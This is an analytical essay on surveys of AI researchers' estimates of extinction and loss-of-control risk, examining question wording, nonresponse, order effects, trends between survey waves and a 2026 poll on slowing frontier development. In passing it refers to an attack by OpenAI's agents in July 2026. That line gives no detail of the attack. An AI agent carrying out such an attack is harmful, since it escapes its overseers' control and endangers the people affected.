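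Some researchers prefer not to give a number. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg gave the highest answers, between 60% and 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group said far too little is known to make an estimate.

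When AI Impacts asked for a probability, researchers who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that it can't be estimated could only leave the box empty or type a number they didn't believe in. Hardly anyone leaves it empty, so some of the 5% answers may come from these researchers. A "can't be estimated" button would show how many.

### Does the questionnaire promote the risk?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined a survey invitation in 2023 after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly disliked being asked to assume that somebody will build HLMI, which not every researcher takes for granted. He also thought that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

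A question that assumes HLMI will be built could get higher risk estimates than one that doesn't. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that anyone builds superhuman AI, and a 25% chance that it would destroy us if built. Her overall estimate of the risk is 10%, but she should answer 25% if the question assumes superhuman AI. Quoting the 25% as her overall forecast would exaggerate the risk she sees.

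In the actual survey, though, the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the headline figures, since the question that assumed HLMI got lower answers than the general extinction question, which didn't assume it. The assumption is also useful, because a government deciding whether to let companies build superhuman AI needs to know how dangerous it would be if they succeeded. One of Hanania's readers argues that much of the probability that we survive comes from futures in which AI never becomes superhuman, so a low overall risk is a poor argument for pressing ahead.

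Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He complained that it encourages speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. But naming one would probably have led to higher estimates, as the loss-of-control wording seems to have done.

Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. He is surely right, since they spend well under a minute on each number. This is a serious objection to reading the 5% as a forecast. It is also a reason not to treat the figure as what researchers believe, because someone who has done no analysis may have only a vague feeling to report. But the lack of analysis does little to weaken the claim that researchers don't rule out a catastrophe.

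Grace replied in the article that it is important to know whether most researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that the subject deserves at least one survey. She has also said that half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction. AI Impacts could test whether the questionnaire promotes concern about extinction by comparing the two halves. If those who rated everyday dangers first gave lower estimates of extinction risk, the order of the questions would be influencing the result.

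The article also raises the issue of funding, since AI Impacts has received money from organizations that promote effective altruism. Grace replies that such funding is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to paying respondents so that a broader range of people reply. The funding may explain why somebody runs this survey rather than one about discrimination, but it is less clear how it would lead a researcher to answer 5 instead of 0.

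### The people who stayed away

Refusals like Dietterich's could distort the results. If researchers who find the subject absurd don't respond, the field will look more worried than it is.

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people in 2023, and some 17,200 didn't reply. A tiny informal poll suggested to Grace that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, though she thinks the true share is lower. If all of that 10% would have given extremely bad outcomes a 0% chance, and everyone else would have answered as the respondents did, then by this rough estimate about 53% of the 20,000 would still give at least 5%, and the median would stay at 5%. For the median to fall, about one non-respondent in six would have to be someone who stayed away because of their opinions and would have answered zero.

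In 2024 AI Impacts added a link through which people could explain why they weren't taking part. Twelve people used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent harm that they expected from such research. That is also one in six, but twelve volunteers out of many thousands are no basis for an estimate. One of the two objected to advocacy for slowing AI and the other to long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems", and neither objection implies an answer of zero.

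Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that the survey attracts junior people who get less email. She also points out that AI Impacts leaves out the conferences devoted to AI and ethics. Including them might well change which dangers respondents worry about most.

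### Disagreement as a finding

Hanania approaches the numbers as a non-expert who wants to know whom to trust. He thinks one can probably trust experts when they agree, and he finds that here they don't. He starts from a 2022 chart on which experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. The answers are spread about evenly on a logarithmic scale, so roughly as many fall between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, or between 10% and 100%. Such a distribution has a median of about 3% and a mean of about 14%, and neither figure represents a common view. In the December 2024 survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%.

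Another of his readers replies that a 2% chance of human extinction and a 17% chance call for very similar policies. Whether that is true depends on what a policy costs. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk, whatever the risk is. If it costs as much as a government would pay to avoid a 0.05% chance of catastrophe, it is worth buying whenever the risk is above 0.5%, so researchers who put the risk at 1%, 10% and 25% would all buy it. If it costs as much as the government would pay to avoid a 1% chance, the risk has to be above 10%, and the December 2024 respondents would split evenly.

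The spread in these respondents' risk estimates is compatible with wide agreement on cheap precautions. About three quarters of them gave 1% or more, far above the risk that people accept from, say, a nuclear power station. The agreement disappears for expensive measures, which are the ones politicians argue about.

Hanania also treats the spread in answers as disagreement between researchers. Some of it may come from individual inconsistency, if the same researcher would answer 3% one month and 15% another. The field would then be less divided than it looks, but each answer would be less reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration suggests that much of the disagreement is real, since its two sides remained far apart after eight weeks of argument.

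### Reading the survey as a barometer

Even if no single figure is trustworthy, the changes between waves might be. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high still shows whether someone is gaining weight. AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from wave to wave for this purpose. If the true level of concern in a wave is C and the wording adds a distortion D, the survey records C + D, and the change between two waves is

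(C₂ − C₁) + (D₂ − D₁).

The second part disappears only if the distortion hasn't changed, which identical wording doesn't guarantee. The phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" may have sounded like science fiction to many researchers in 2022, but since the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, it may remind them of a news story.

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI moved one year closer, while the equivalent date for full automation of labor moved 28 years further away. In 2022 a journalist could honestly have reported either that researchers' expectations had hardly changed or that researchers had become much more sceptical, depending on which question they cited.

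Between 2022 and 2023 the two dates came forward by 13 and 48 years. Grace and colleagues also compared 32 narrower tasks included in both waves, and the expected dates came forward for 21 of them and went back for 11. The average shift was only one year, but most of these tasks were less than ten years away to begin with. A task that moves from 2030 to 2029 between the two waves goes from eight years away to six, a quarter less. HLMI went from 37 years away to 24, about a third less. Since forecasts for concrete tasks and for a broadly defined milestone changed by similar proportions, researchers probably really did come to expect faster progress that year.

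There is no comparable evidence of a trend in concern. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%, which could reflect a settled view or a habitual answer, even though the share of high answers fell between 2022 and 2023. Researchers were also predicting earlier dates for HLMI over that period, so one might have expected more concern. They may have found chatbots reassuring, or different people may have replied, although Grace and colleagues say that respondents from the four added venues had similar opinions to the rest.

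The jump in the general extinction median from 5% to 10% in 2024 is also hard to interpret, because a few more answers of 10% could have caused it. The shares of respondents who answered above 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% in each wave would track opinion better than the median. Because AI Impacts assigns question wordings at random in every wave, it can also check whether the effects of wording stay constant. If the loss-of-control wording raised the share of answers at 10% or above by 4 points in 2023 and by 12 points in the next wave, the phrase itself would have become more alarming, and only part of any rise under that wording would reflect a general increase in concern.

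### Questions that need no probability

Researchers who find percentages meaningless may still have firm opinions about AI. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?", and only 3% named existential risk. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team values the answers as a picture of how the people closest to the technology see its risks, not as predictions.

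An open question can't suggest an answer to respondents, which answers Dietterich's main complaint. But it records only each respondent's greatest worry, so it misses anyone who ranks extinction second. Grace adds that the London survey had a response rate of 4%, against 15% for hers, and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. She is defending her own survey, but a low response rate matters for any claim about a whole field.

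Surveys can also ask respondents to rate their concern. In 2023 more than half of the AI Impacts respondents thought that "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about several scenarios, including AI spreading misinformation, strengthening authoritarian rulers and worsening inequality. A rating avoids the trouble with tiny probabilities, but it mixes together how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how much others are already doing about it. Two people who are equally concerned may also choose different labels. A person's ranking of the scenarios is probably more reliable than the level of concern she reports, because the ranking only requires her to use the labels consistently.

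### Slower, paused or as now

Views on the pace of AI development have become newsworthy. Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The figures and timing match those of a survey by Cybernews, a computer security news site.

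Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews surveyed 103 people online between 1 and 9 October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to papers or preprints on AI. On the pace of frontier development, 39.2% wanted it slower, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. These percentages fit 40, 16 and 26 people out of 102. The other 20 presumably wanted to go faster or had no view.

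"More than half" means 56 people out of 102, or 55%. If exactly half of all AI researchers held this view, a random sample of 102 would include 56 or more who held it about one time in five. Playtech warns that the survey doesn't represent a consensus of the scientific community. "Stopping" is also too strong, since the option was a temporary pause. The majority also depends on the survey having offered "slower" as a mild option. If Cybernews had offered only a pause or the current pace, at least 36 of the 40 people who chose "slower" would have had to pick the pause to keep it above half.

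There are some reasons to think that researchers' answers about the pace of AI are more considered than their probabilities of extinction. By October 2026, slowing down was a public controversy that researchers could hardly have missed. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* mentions the tension after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and spoke of fears that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade. People are also used to saying whether something should go faster or slower, which doesn't require converting a feeling into a number.

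On the other hand, the same news may have brought one side of the argument to mind more readily, as Zaller and Feldman's account would predict. It is also easy to favor slowing down when the question doesn't mention who would enforce it, how large the slowdown would be, or what happens if China doesn't slow down. A researcher could have a considered wish for more caution without a considered view on any policy that would bring it about.

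Tech Brew (2025) reports, from an earlier survey, that researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable were more likely to favor fast development and to see more benefits than risks. Random answers wouldn't show this pattern, but it might come from general enthusiasm for AI rather than from reasoning. Inevitability is not in itself an argument for speed, and someone who thinks the technology is coming anyway could equally conclude that we should take our time.

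The Cybernews answers allow a similar check. Some 65 respondents found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. If the 56 who favored slowing or pausing did so because of that risk, nearly all of them should be among the 65. If many are not, those respondents may have had other reasons, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, or no particular reason. Cybernews could quickly find out by tabulating one answer against the other.

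According to Alliancy, more than four in ten of these researchers gave an AI catastrophe this century a probability of at least 10%. In 2023, 41% of those who saw AI Impacts' hundred-year wording gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least the same probability. The samples and probably the definitions differ, and three eventful years separate the surveys. The similar results could mean that a large minority of researchers has held much the same view throughout, or that a large minority gives 10% by default when asked.
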